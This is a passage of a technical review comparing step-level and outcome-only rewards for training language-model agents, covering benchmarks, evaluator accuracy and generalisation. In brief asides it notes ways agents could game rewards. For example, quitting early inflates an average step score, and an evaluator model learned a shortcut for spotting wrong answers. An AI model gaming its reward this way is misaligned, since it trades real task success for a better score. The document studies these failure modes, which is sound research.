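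A good score in an unfamiliar environment doesn't show that step rewards generalise, because an agent that is better at its training tasks will often be better elsewhere too. What matters is how its lead over an outcome-only agent, trained on the same tasks, changes with distance from those tasks. Suppose the lead is ten points on the training tasks. If it grows to 20 in a new environment, step rewards taught something that carries over unusually well. If it shrinks to two, most of what they taught was local. (Points are a crude unit for this, since the lead has to shrink if both agents fail at nearly everything.)

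### New types of household task

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLVMR* that outcome-only training often reinforces flawed or inefficient reasoning, which leaves agents brittle. Their agent tags its reasoning as, for example, planning, exploration or reflection, and rules in code reward actions that help solve the task. Training combines these rewards with the outcome reward.

Researchers tested agents in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The tests covered seen tasks, unseen tasks of familiar types, and task types absent from training. On the hardest unseen split, their 7-billion-parameter agent completed 83.6% of tasks. They attribute its gains to fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors.

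New task types can be much harder than new rooms. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on four of ALFWorld's six task types succeeded on 58.1% and 36.0% of tasks in the other two. Training the agent across several attempts at the same task, so that it learned to explore in the early ones, raised these figures by about 23 and 14 points. The two studies trained their agents differently, so the gap between these scores and 83.6% doesn't measure the effect of step rewards. But the gains from training across attempts suggest that better exploration can improve generalisation a lot without a step evaluator.

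New task types in ALFWorld also have much in common with the types used in training. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the six types into three difficulty levels by the number of sub-goals they need, then trains on one level and tests on the others. The commands are the same at every level, and every task begins with finding an object of the right kind. An agent that gets good at searching rooms will therefore do better on every type, including those it has never seen. RLVMR and DM-PRM both reward good exploration, so their gains may come largely from this skill, which might be of little use to a customer-service agent.

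*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), which penalises an agent for repeating uninformative actions, also found a larger benefit outside the training rooms. The agent's lead over GiGPO, which credits steps using outcomes alone, roughly doubled to about 12 points in unseen rooms. It finished the same tasks in 12.4 actions on average, against 14.7 for GiGPO, mostly by moving around less. However, 97.4% of its actions were possible when it took them, slightly below GiGPO's 98.0%. The penalty seems to have reduced wasted effort without making the agent better at following the environment's rules.

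But agents trained only on outcome rewards can generalise well to new rooms. *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward only for task completion and reports 97.78% success in ALFWorld, with a gap of less than 4% between familiar and unfamiliar environments.

### Exact step rewards in puzzles

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, tested transfer over a much larger distance. They trained agents on puzzles that a program can solve, so that the program could also score each action. An action earns +1 if the solver considers it one of the best available, 0 if it is legal but not among the best, and −1 if it is illegal. (In Sudoku, a wrong digit also earns −1.)

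In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, every move that begins a shortest solution earns +1. In Sudoku, the agent earns +1 for filling a cell whose digit is forced or, if there is none, a cell with the fewest possible digits. In Minesweeper, a solver lists every arrangement of mines consistent with the visible board. If a cell contains a mine in 3 of 12 arrangements, its risk is 25%. The agent earns +1 for revealing a safe cell or flagging a certain mine or, if neither is possible, for revealing the cell with the lowest risk. That guess earns +1 even if it hits a mine, whereas an outcome reward would penalise it.

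During training, the agent proposes four actions at each position. Each action's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the mean reward of the four, and the environment carries out one of the highest-scoring actions. The reward does not depend on the final result of the game. The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model trained separately on each puzzle.

| Puzzle | Untrained | Outcome rewards (GRPO) | Monte Carlo step scores (VinePPO) | Exact step rewards |
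|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 28.4% |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% |
| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 32.6% |

VinePPO scores steps by running three continuations from each position. Its failure in Sudoku makes sense because if an agent never solves the puzzle, all its continuations fail, so they don't show which digits were right. The solver doesn't have this problem. However, Yuan and colleagues did not match total computation across methods, and each figure comes from one trained model.

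The transfer experiments used a related base model, trained either on mathematics problems alone or on mathematics problems and all three puzzles. The puzzle rewards were either outcome rewards or exact step rewards. None of the tests below appeared in training.

| Test | Untrained | Mathematics only | With puzzles, outcome rewards | With puzzles, step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven reasoning tests, average | 29.5% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 52.8% |
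| ALFWorld success | 1.3% | 11.6% | 11.0% | 16.1% |
| WebShop average score | 8.3 | 21.8 | 32.8 | 42.0 |
| WebShop perfect purchases | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Step rewards did best on every line of the results, but their lead shrank from between 16 and 52 points in the puzzles to 5.1 points in ALFWorld and 1.4 points across the reasoning tests. The 1.4-point lead comes from two 30-question competition exams and BBH, a collection of varied reasoning problems. On three of the other four reasoning tests, step and outcome rewards differed by less than a point, and on the fourth, outcome rewards led by two points.

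The agents also performed poorly on WebShop. A score of 42 with 1.3% perfect purchases means that the agent often bought an item with a few of the right features but hardly ever the right item. The ALFWorld gain was only about seven more successes in 134 games. Still, the training puzzles have little in common with household tasks such as heating a potato, and outcome rewards on the same puzzles did not improve ALFWorld results at all. This is some evidence that step rewards can teach habits that transfer, if only weakly.

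Yuan and colleagues also made the Sokoban scores less reliable by swapping the rewards +1 and 0 with a fixed probability for each legal action the agent proposed. Success fell from 28.4% with correct scores to 14.6% when they swapped 20% of them and 16.8% when they swapped 40%. In theory, swapping 40% should be far worse, because the average reward gap between good and bad actions is then only a third of what it is at 20%. The reversed order is probably noise, because each condition had only one training run and the results varied by more than three points between evaluations.

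A 20% error rate halved the benefit, a larger loss than one might expect from random errors. This may be partly because training used the scores both to update the policy and to choose which action to carry out, so a wrong score could also send the agent to a worse position. The agents trained with corrupted scores still did slightly better than the one trained with outcome rewards (12.2%), but the errors were random, so an agent could not learn to exploit them.

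### Customer service in an unfamiliar domain

Customer service has no solver, so for Tau2-Bench, Yuan and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, as the expert. At each point in a conversation, the expert proposed three actions. The agent earned +1 for matching any of them, 0 for another valid action and −1 for an invalid one. Agents trained on airline and retail tasks, so the telecom tasks measured their performance in a domain outside the training set. The table gives the average success rate over three trials per task.

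| Tasks | Untrained | Outcome rewards | Step rewards | Lead of step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, training | 42.0% | 48.1% | 54.3% | 6.2 |
| Airline, new | 26.1% | 34.8% | 46.4% | 11.6 |
| Retail, training | 47.0% | 56.3% | 67.8% | 11.5 |
| Retail, new | 41.5% | 43.4% | 55.3% | 11.9 |
| Telecom, new domain | 20.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% | 9.0 |

The step-reward agent's lead shows no clear trend as tasks get further from the training set. In airline tasks it nearly doubles, to 11.6 points, between the training tasks and the new ones, but there are only 23 new tasks, so the standard error is at least eight points. In retail the lead stays almost the same, as one would expect if the step-reward agent had simply learned more in the same number of updates.

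Most of the step-reward agent's nine-point lead in telecom exists because outcome training lowered the other agent's success rate by 6.7 points. Step-reward training raised the rate by only 2.3 points, or about eight more successes in 342 trials, so neither method taught much about telecom. Both trained agents were less consistent than the untrained model, which solved 7.0% of the telecom tasks in all three trials, compared with 4.4% for the step-reward agent and none for the outcome-reward agent.

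The expert also had a large advantage over the agent because its prompt contained the customer's hidden scenario, the evaluation criteria and the reference solution. An agent that learns to match this expert learns partly from that information, while the outcome-only agent learns only whether it passed.

### Search agents

*Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025) compares step-level and outcome-level rewards for agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Its agent, ReasonRAG, decides at each step whether to search, what to search for, which evidence to extract and when to answer. A tree search explores alternative decisions, and Shortest Path Reward Estimation scores them. The agent then learns from pairs of better and worse steps by direct preference optimisation, which iStar also uses for its evaluator.

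ReasonRAG was trained on 5,000 questions and 13,000 pairs of steps. On five question-answering benchmarks, it outperformed Search-R1, an agent trained with outcome rewards on 90,000 questions and about 270,000 intermediate steps. However, the number of questions doesn't reflect the tree search that produced ReasonRAG's pairs, which took much of the work.

ReasonRAG and Search-R1 also differ in more than their rewards. ReasonRAG learns from a fixed set of preferences, while Search-R1 learns by reinforcement learning from its own new attempts, and their training questions differ. A fairer test would use the same tree search for both agents, then train one on pairs of steps and the other on pairs of complete trajectories. For now, the result supports ReasonRAG as an efficient way to train a search agent more than it supports step rewards in general.

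### Evaluators that guide an agent at test time

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) report what looks like much stronger evidence of generalisation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter evaluator on WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld to predict the value that a tree search assigned to each situation. They then tested it in six other environments, including text games, mazes and tools for querying databases. In these tests, an unmodified language model made five attempts at each task and the evaluator chose one.

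This raised the average score across all nine environments from 52.7 to 61.5. Averaged by environment, the gain was 7.6 points in the three where the evaluator had been trained and 9.7 in the six where it had not. The second figure is raised substantially by a 28-point gain in Maze, which seems to contain only 25 test tasks, since all of its scores are multiples of 4%. Without Maze, the gain in new environments averages 6.0 points. The evaluator lowered the score on one of the text games by 4.4 points.

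A prompted judge also chose from five attempts, but averaged 52.1, slightly below a single attempt without an evaluator. The improvement therefore did not come from the five attempts alone. The trained evaluator had learned something useful about situations in environments it had never seen.

Xia and colleagues contrast this with fine-tuning the agent itself, which improved performance in the training environment but worsened it elsewhere. They also changed the wording of the available actions in ALFWorld. AgentGym, an agent trained there, fell from 61.9% success with the original wording to an average of 36.3% across all versions. Under the same changes, the untuned model with the evaluator went from 54.5% to 52.4%. The fine-tuned agent had apparently memorised much of the link between particular phrases and actions.

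None of these experiments tests step rewards in training. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned their agents to imitate successful trajectories, mostly from experts, and left reinforcement learning of the policy to future work. An outcome-only agent trained by reinforcement learning might not have memorised the wording in the same way. In one comparison, they added successful trajectories from their own search trees, a crude form of outcome training, and training the evaluator still worked better. Their result shows that an evaluator can transfer when the agent still uses it at test time, but an agent trained with step rewards normally has to work without one.

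Guided search also requires an environment where the agent can attempt a task repeatedly with little consequence. Choosing the best of five shopping trips requires making all five, which in a real shop could mean five purchases. Beam search, which gave AgentRM a slightly higher average of 63.3, keeps several partial trajectories and expands the best ones, so it needs several copies of the environment or a way to return to earlier states.

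The evaluator's benefit also varied by agent. It raised the average score of a 70-billion-parameter model by 12.6 points but that of a 1-billion-parameter model by only 2.9. It raised one 14-billion-parameter model's average by 7.2 points but lowered its score on the database-query tasks from 80.0 to 48.3. A failure that depends this strongly on the agent would be worrying in training, where the evaluator has to keep scoring a policy as it changes.

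*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also concentrates on guiding search. Its evaluator predicts both promise, the chance of eventual success after a step, and progress, the change in that chance since the previous step. In the paper's example, an agent has to leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment, which may look like a detour but is necessary.

They add a second term to the evaluator's training loss to make it sensitive to such changes. Suppose the true chances of success after two consecutive steps are 0.4 and 0.6. An evaluator that predicts 0.5 for both is off by 0.1 each time, and so is one that predicts 0.5 and 0.7. The added term compares the predicted change with the true change, so it penalises only the first evaluator, by (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04. The labels come mainly from the agent's existing trajectories and the evaluator's own predictions along them, which avoids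 running many continuations from every step.

Xi and colleagues tested beam search in WebShop, in BabyAI (instructions in a small grid world) and in TextCraft (crafting items from recipes). With a 3-billion-parameter model and the widest search, AgentPRM scored 76.0 in WebShop, compared with 57.0 for a learned outcome evaluator. Its lead was 13.4 points in TextCraft and 6.1 in BabyAI. With a smaller model in WebShop, widening the search reduced the outcome evaluator's score from 19.5 to 8.0 and raised AgentPRM's from 30.5 to 62.5. A wider search gives an evaluator more chances to pick a trajectory that it overrates, which seems to have badly hurt the outcome evaluator's results.

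These results favour step evaluators for search, but they compare only learned evaluators and don't show whether training with step rewards beats training with a correct outcome checker. They also come from the kinds of environment the evaluators were built for, so they are even weaker evidence about out-of-domain tasks than AgentRM's results. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), a separate work that also calls its method AgentPRM, does train a policy with a process reward model. Its small models beat agents based on GPT-4o in ALFWorld, but this doesn't show how well outcome-only training would have done.

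### Do outcome rewards reinforce lucky paths?

In the RLVMR paper, Zhang and colleagues give the usual explanation for better generalisation from step rewards, which is that outcome training also reinforces the bad actions in successful trajectories. An agent may then learn habits that happen to work in its training environment but fail elsewhere.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, argue that this is wrong on average. Suppose an agent takes a flawed action with probability q, and the action lowers the chance of success from P to P − r. The average chance of success is then P − qr. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, attempts with the flawed action have an expected advantage of

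(P − r) − (P − qr) = −r(1 − q)

This is negative whenever the action does harm and the agent doesn't always take it. An occasional lucky success reinforces the action, but failures discourage it more. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the sign, because the advantages in a group still add up to zero and a success still gets a higher advantage than a failure.

The argument works less well for wasteful actions. If the shopping agent opens the leather boots, goes back and buys the right sneakers, the detour uses a few turns but may not change its chance of success. In that case r is 0, the expected advantage is 0, and outcome training does not discourage the detour. The same habit could become harmful in a larger shop, where the agent might run out of turns. So outcome rewards should gradually remove harmful actions but can leave wasteful ones in place. RLVMR and the penalty on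 uninformative actions seem to reduce the wasteful ones.

Methods other than a step evaluator can also reduce wasted steps. GiGPO's discount, for example, already gives less credit to an action that leads to a detour. If wasted steps explain most of the difference in generalisation, a small penalty per step might achieve much of what a step evaluator does.

Liu and colleagues report that repetition persists in training even though it is more common in failed attempts than successful ones. They cite Zhang and colleagues' finding that agents repeat actions more after GRPO training. In ALFWorld, Liu and colleagues measured an increase in firmly established repetition, meaning repeated actions that the agent chose at least five times in ten trials.

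They attribute this to the similarity of agents' training data. Consecutive prompts differ by little more than a new observation, and the same few commands recur. When they updated a model on one ALFWorld example, its probabilities for actions in other examples also changed, especially for the same action in a different situation. Rewarding an agent for going to a cabinet when that is sensible can therefore make it more likely to go there in situations where it shouldn't.

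Whether this matters depends on how common the bad action already is. The expected correction is the advantage above times the action's frequency, or −qr(1 − q), which is largest in size at q = 0.5. Suppose r is 0.2 and similar good actions push the bad one upwards with a constant strength of 0.03 (invented figures). If the agent takes the bad action half the time, the correction is 0.05, and the action's frequency falls until it settles at about 18%. If the agent takes it 90% of the time, the correction is only 0.018, and the action becomes even more common. In this model, that happens whenever the starting frequency is above about 82%.

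A real push would not be constant, because it fades as the good actions become established. But the model explains how outcome training can strengthen some bad habits even though their average advantage is negative. Step penalties can help by increasing the correction, although Liu and colleagues point out that step rewards may also strengthen the push from good actions. Their remedy is to train the agent to classify actions as good or bad, so that it represents them differently. This also requires some information about individual steps, but doesn't use it as a reward.

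### Faster learning or borrowed knowledge?

Step rewards might also do better on new tasks simply because they speed up learning. Most of DM-PRM's early lead over GiGPO in seen rooms disappeared with longer training, so an early test in new rooms could have made step rewards look much better at generalising than they were. The retail results from Tau2-Bench also fit this explanation, because the lead was about the same on training tasks and new ones.

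*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that outcome rewards themselves are the problem. It identifies two practical obstacles to outcome-only training. Too few tasks produce a mix of successful and failed attempts, and the policy drifts too far during training. A 14-billion-parameter agent trained on only 90 tasks, with a method designed to address both obstacles, reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. This kind of drift may explain why the outcome-only agent became worse at telecom. If so, a better outcome-only method would remove much of the nine-point lead.

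The remaining possibility is that the evaluator passes on knowledge the outcome-only agent never receives. This was clearly part of what happened in customer service, where the expert had the reference solution, and it applies to the puzzles too. Yuan and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of their method, each update initially points in the same direction as training the agent to imitate the actions of its own that the solver approves. They did not compare their agents with agents trained to imitate the solver directly. Rules like those in RLVMR don't need a stronger judge, but they still contain their author's knowledge of how to search well.

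A few extra training runs could separate these explanations. To test the effect of speed, researchers could train the outcome-only agent until it matches the step-reward agent on the training tasks before comparing them on new ones. If the step-reward agent's lead disappears, step rewards saved training time without improving generalisation. To test the effect of waste, researchers could give the outcome-only agent a small penalty for each step and see whether it catches up.

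It is harder to rule out that the agent generalises because it has learned what the evaluator knows. One control trains an agent to imitate the evaluator's preferred actions. Another gives an agent the outcome of each attempt and the average of the evaluator's step scores for that attempt. This agent benefits from the evaluator's knowledge but gets no step-by-step credit, so if it generalises as well as the agent rewarded at each step, the division into steps was not what helped. A third control replaces the evaluator with a copy of the agent's starting model that has no access to reference solutions.

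Starting with the puzzles would take little compute, because a solver can supply both exact scores and actions to imitate. Yuan and colleagues found that the solver took about a tenth of a second per step in Sokoban and less than a thousandth of a second in Sudoku and Minesweeper.

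## How accurate step evaluators are

Few tasks other than puzzles have a solver that can score each step exactly, so agents have to learn from evaluators that make mistakes. Researchers measure these mistakes by giving an evaluator a fixed set of trajectories and comparing its verdicts with labels they trust. In the most detailed test on agents' steps, the best model agreed with human labels 82% of the time, and many smaller models agreed less often than they would have by marking every step as correct.

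### Labelling every step

*AgentProcessBench*, a test from March 2026, contains 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps. Five language models each attempted 200 tasks from four sources: HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles), GAIA (harder research questions), BFCL (multi-turn tool use) and Tau2-Bench (customer service). Human experts labelled each step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful, for example because the agent misread a result or broke company policy. They labelled a step 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, as when a valid web address returned an error.

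Without the neutral label, an evaluator would have to reward or penalise fruitless exploration. Agents can't always avoid such exploration because they often can't predict what an action will reveal.

After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. The correction gets +1. If the shopping agent opens the leather boots, goes back and buys the right sneakers, only opening the boots gets −1.

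The experts' agreement of 89.1% may be partly due to labels from three language models, which they could see while they worked. But when a separate group labelled 100 of the trajectories without seeing the models' labels, 84.1% of its labels matched the originals. The final labels matched those of the three models only 67% to 72% of the time, so the experts were not simply copying them.

The benchmark uses two measures. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the evaluator's label matches the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the evaluator finds the same first mistake as the human annotators, or correctly finds none. The table gives results for seven of the 20 models tested.

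| Evaluator | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 63.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 57.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Gemini's step accuracy is close to the 84.1% that the second group of people achieved. However, roughly 63% of all steps are correct, so an evaluator that always answered +1 would score about 63%, which is higher than eight of the 11 open models scored. Even Gemini failed to locate the first mistake in a third of trajectories.

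Both Gemini and the best open model often gave +1 to steps that didn't deserve it. GRPO would cancel this leniency if it applied equally to all steps, but the leniency raises the scores of bad steps in particular, which narrows the gap between good and bad ones. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the models often marked them +1 too. Since only about 5% of steps are neutral, an evaluator that never used the label would lose at most about five points of step accuracy. High step accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can judge exploration.

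Averaging step labels can also be misleading, even when the labels are correct. Of the five agents, the one with the lowest success rate had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before making more mistakes. An agent rewarded by its average step label could therefore increase its reward by quitting early.

The step labels still helped to choose between finished attempts. On GAIA, DeepSeek-V3.2 (with reasoning) picked a successful attempt out of eight for 56.6% of tasks when it judged only the outcome. This rose to 64.2% when it also used step labels to choose among the attempts it expected to succeed. Gemini improved from 56.6% to 58.5%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, so the gains would be four tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2 and one for Gemini.

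### Picking the right action

An easier kind of test shows the evaluator two possible next actions and asks which is better. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 such pairs, built from four tool-use benchmarks. Some of the wrong actions come from steps where a model deviated from a reference solution. Others come from complete failed attempts, after which a language model found the first mistake and wrote a correction. Three language models then checked the pairs, and people agreed with the result in 96% of a sample of 100.

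In one pair, a user wants to copy some files into a backup folder. The wrong action gives the copy tool full file paths, but the tool works only within the current directory, so the agent has to change directory first. An evaluator can't spot the mistake unless it takes the tool's rules into account.

Guessing would score 50%. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 75.1% and GPT-5 74.4%, while three evaluators built for mathematics scored between 50.8% and 52.8%. Li and colleagues also trained a small evaluator by reinforcement learning on some of the pairs from two of the four sources. It had the highest average, 78.6%, but only because it scored 86.4% on BFCL, one of those two sources. GPT-5 scored 44.1% on BFCL and Claude 4.5 Haiku 45.9%. On the other three sources, the small evaluator averaged 76%, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku each averaged about 85%.

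It is odd for strong models to do worse than chance, especially since GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku helped check the labels. Perhaps the BFCL pairs depend on conventions that the small evaluator had learned, or many of their labels are wrong.

*Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder format for web navigation, in which the evaluator ranks one action by a human expert against four wrong ones at each step. Its strictest measure requires the evaluator to rank the expert's action first at every step of a trajectory. An evaluator that is right on 90% of steps would do this for only 35% of ten-step trajectories.

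Web-Shepherd writes a checklist of subgoals for the task and scores each action by how far it advances them. Its developers tested it on tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, where it ranked the expert's action first at every step in 85% of trajectories. GPT-4o, also using a checklist, did so in 15%. All the scores on these tasks are multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were only 20 trajectories, in which case Web-Shepherd succeeded on 17 and GPT-4o on three. On three larger sets from another source, Web-Shepherd scored 51% to 61% and GPT-4o 5% to 12%.

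These figures partly measure agreement with one expert's route, though other routes can also work. Kim and colleagues filtered out some valid alternatives, but Web-Shepherd learned from pairs built in much the same way and may have learned what an expert would typically do. Even so, when it chose among five proposed actions at each step on 165 live tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 23.6% to 34.5% and GPT-4o's from 31.5% to 39.4%. When GPT-4o-mini was the evaluator instead, GPT-4o's rate fell to 26.7%, so a poor evaluator can lower an agent's success rate.

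Web-Shepherd's mistakes included giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the necessary information, and listing a filter as a subgoal on a site that had none. Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning with Web-Shepherd to future work, so it is unknown whether an agent trained on its scores would learn to avoid scrolling.

### When a wrong step scores well

Many evaluators learn from Monte Carlo labels, which measure how often an agent succeeds when it continues from a given step. Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer wants to change a flight and the agent opens the wrong booking. The agent usually notices, and still completes the change 75% of the time. Opening the right booking would have raised that only to 80%, because the fare rules are tricky either way.

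With eight continuations from each step, the wrong step will score at least as high as the right one in about 52% of comparisons. Hard labels mark a step as good if even one continuation succeeds, so they will almost always mark both steps as good. An evaluator trained on these labels is unlikely to learn that opening the wrong booking is a mistake.

In mathematics, solutions with right answers contain wrong steps more often when the problems are harder. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions from 12 models, and mathematicians marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. It discarded about 30% of solutions because too few annotators agreed, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the hardest cases. Among the solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, 18.8% on the MATH collection, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and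 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

On this benchmark, Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, found that evaluators trained on Monte Carlo labels did worse overall than those trained on human labels. Monte Carlo labels gave better results on the grade-school problems, with an F1 score of 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels, but much worse results on Omni-MATH, with 19.8 against 44.3. The evaluator trained on Monte Carlo labels located the mistake in only 12% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions and rejected nearly half of the flawless ones. These false rejections may come from errors in the labels, because on a hard problem all the continuations from a correct step can fail, and the step is then labelled as wrong.

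The difference is clearest for solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. An evaluator trained on the public Math-Shepherd data, which uses Monte Carlo labels, detected the wrong step in an average of 3.8% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues also found that four public evaluators gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so these evaluators were largely assessing the answer rather than each step.

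As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and a judge model agreed on where the first mistake was. This removed about 60% of the data, and the resulting evaluator found mistakes much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. But it was only about as good as one trained on the judge's labels alone, so most of the improvement may have come from the judge's labels.

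Agents also make mistakes and later repair them. In AgentProcessBench, between 4% and 14% of the steps in successful trajectories were wrong, depending on the source of the task.

### Evaluators in an unfamiliar domain

Evaluators built for mathematics did no better than chance on tool use, but they can do well on programming problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, AAAI 2026) trained one evaluator on mathematics and another on code, then had each choose among candidate programs. Across three program-writing models and four benchmarks, the mathematics evaluator chose a correct program 63.6% of the time on average, compared with 62.6% for the code evaluator and 60.8% for majority voting.

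This is less surprising than it sounds, because both evaluators started from the same general 72-billion-parameter model, which had already learned a lot about code. Step labels generated by a language model may also have limited the code evaluator. The experiment tested only selection among finished programs, not agents or policy training.

This result and the ToolPRMBench result may differ because the ability to check an argument carries over between subjects, while knowledge of a particular environment does not. Training on mathematics could help an evaluator check reasoning about a program, which resembles a mathematical solution, but not whether a copy tool accepts full paths. The mathematics evaluators in ToolPRMBench were also about a tenth of the size, which could explain the difference too, and we can't tell from these two studies which explanation is right.

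An evaluator's accuracy also depends on how it is trained. Li and colleagues trained three versions of their small evaluator and tested them on the two sources that supplied no training data. Before training, the underlying model averaged 64.9%. Training it to imitate correct choices lowered this to 51.6%, and training it to imitate both correct choices and a larger model's reasoning lowered it to 56.0%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 79.0%.

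*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, trains an evaluator with reinforcement learning but no step labels. Its method, TIPS, has a model reason about a solution, label each step and predict whether the final answer is right. The model earns a reward only if that last prediction is correct. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Two prompted commercial models, GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, scored about 79, while an older reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 87.9.

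On AgentProcessBench, the same method raised the first-error accuracy of the same underlying model only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Two other models gained 2.5 and 4.5 points. The two benchmarks use different measures, but the gap in gains is large. The paper attributes this gap to the looser connection between steps and outcomes in agent tasks, where an agent can fail by omitting an action or gathering too little evidence, even if none of its steps was clearly wrong.

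The paper also expresses this argument as a bound. The model's reasoning must contain at least this much information about which steps are correct:

uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty from wrong predictions − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known

Suppose success and failure look equally likely before the model reasons, so the uncertainty about the outcome is one bit. If the model then predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If knowing the step labels leaves only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, as it might in mathematics, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If it leaves 0.6 bits, the bound is negative, and the reasoning could contain no information about the steps.

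Even in mathematics, better outcome predictions don't always lead to better step labels. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way, it quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined, which its outcome accuracy alone didn't reveal. They suspect it had learned a shortcut for recognising wrong answers.

### Does a more accurate evaluator train a better agent?

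During training, an evaluator often has to judge steps that follow earlier mistakes. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects evaluators that are simple classifiers of the agent's internal activity. Some take hidden states as input, which are the numbers a model uses to represent the text so far. Others take attention patterns, which show what earlier text the model is using.

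Kim and colleagues had the evaluators score identical steps after a correct history and after one that contained a mistake. The mistake made the hidden-state evaluators much less accurate, but had a smaller effect on those that used attention. They then tested whether the evaluators could tell steps that repaired an earlier mistake from steps that smoothly continued it. The hidden-state evaluators did no better than chance, and some did worse, because they tended to prefer the steps that continued the mistake. Used as a reward, such an evaluator would discourage an agent from correcting itself.

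PAIR, their own evaluator, uses attention patterns to correct the hidden-state score. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO, changing only the source of the step rewards, to check whether the evaluators that judged steps most accurately also produced the best agents. The table shows results for ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use online services. AUROC is the probability that an evaluator scores a random correct step above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

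| Evaluator | AUROC | Trained agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, without further adjustment | 0.813 | 41.5% |
| Attention, all layers | 0.777 | 36.1% |
| Hidden state, last token | 0.765 | 38.4% |
| Hidden state and attention together | 0.760 | 37.8% |
| Spread of attention | 0.756 | 38.7% |
| Hidden state, average over tokens | 0.737 | 39.2% |
| Share of attention on earlier context | 0.730 | 39.3% |
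| Change in hidden state between layers | 0.595 | 40.3% |

PAIR ranks first on both AUROC and the success rate of the trained agent. Among the other seven evaluators, the ranking by AUROC is almost the exact reverse of the ranking by success. Of these seven, the evaluator with an AUROC closest to chance produced the most successful agent, which did slightly better than an agent trained on outcome rewards alone (38.8% success). On GTA, a smaller set of tool-use tasks, AUROC and success were unrelated across the eight evaluators other than PAIR that can be compared in the same way.

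The reversal may well be chance, since each success rate is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of about three points. But these results show no sign that a moderately higher AUROC leads to a better agent. PAIR's lead also depends on more than accuracy. Its best result on ToolBench, 45.0%, came from comparing each step's score with the trajectory's running average, an adjustment the other evaluators did not get. Without it, PAIR was slightly behind a prompted GPT-4o-mini judge, which reached 42.0%.

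AUROC may be a poor guide to how useful an evaluator is for GRPO, because AUROC compares steps from all tasks, while GRPO compares attempts at the same task. An evaluator can get a high AUROC by scoring steps in easy tasks high and steps in hard tasks low, but this doesn't help GRPO distinguish better attempts at a task from worse ones. These evaluators also use the internal activity of the model being trained, which changes with every update, so they may become less accurate during training.

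Benchmark accuracy seems more useful for predicting how well an evaluator will guide a fixed agent. In ToolPRMBench, evaluators with higher scores produced larger gains when they guided a search over eight candidates, and those that scored below 50% often made results worse.

### How training changes the test

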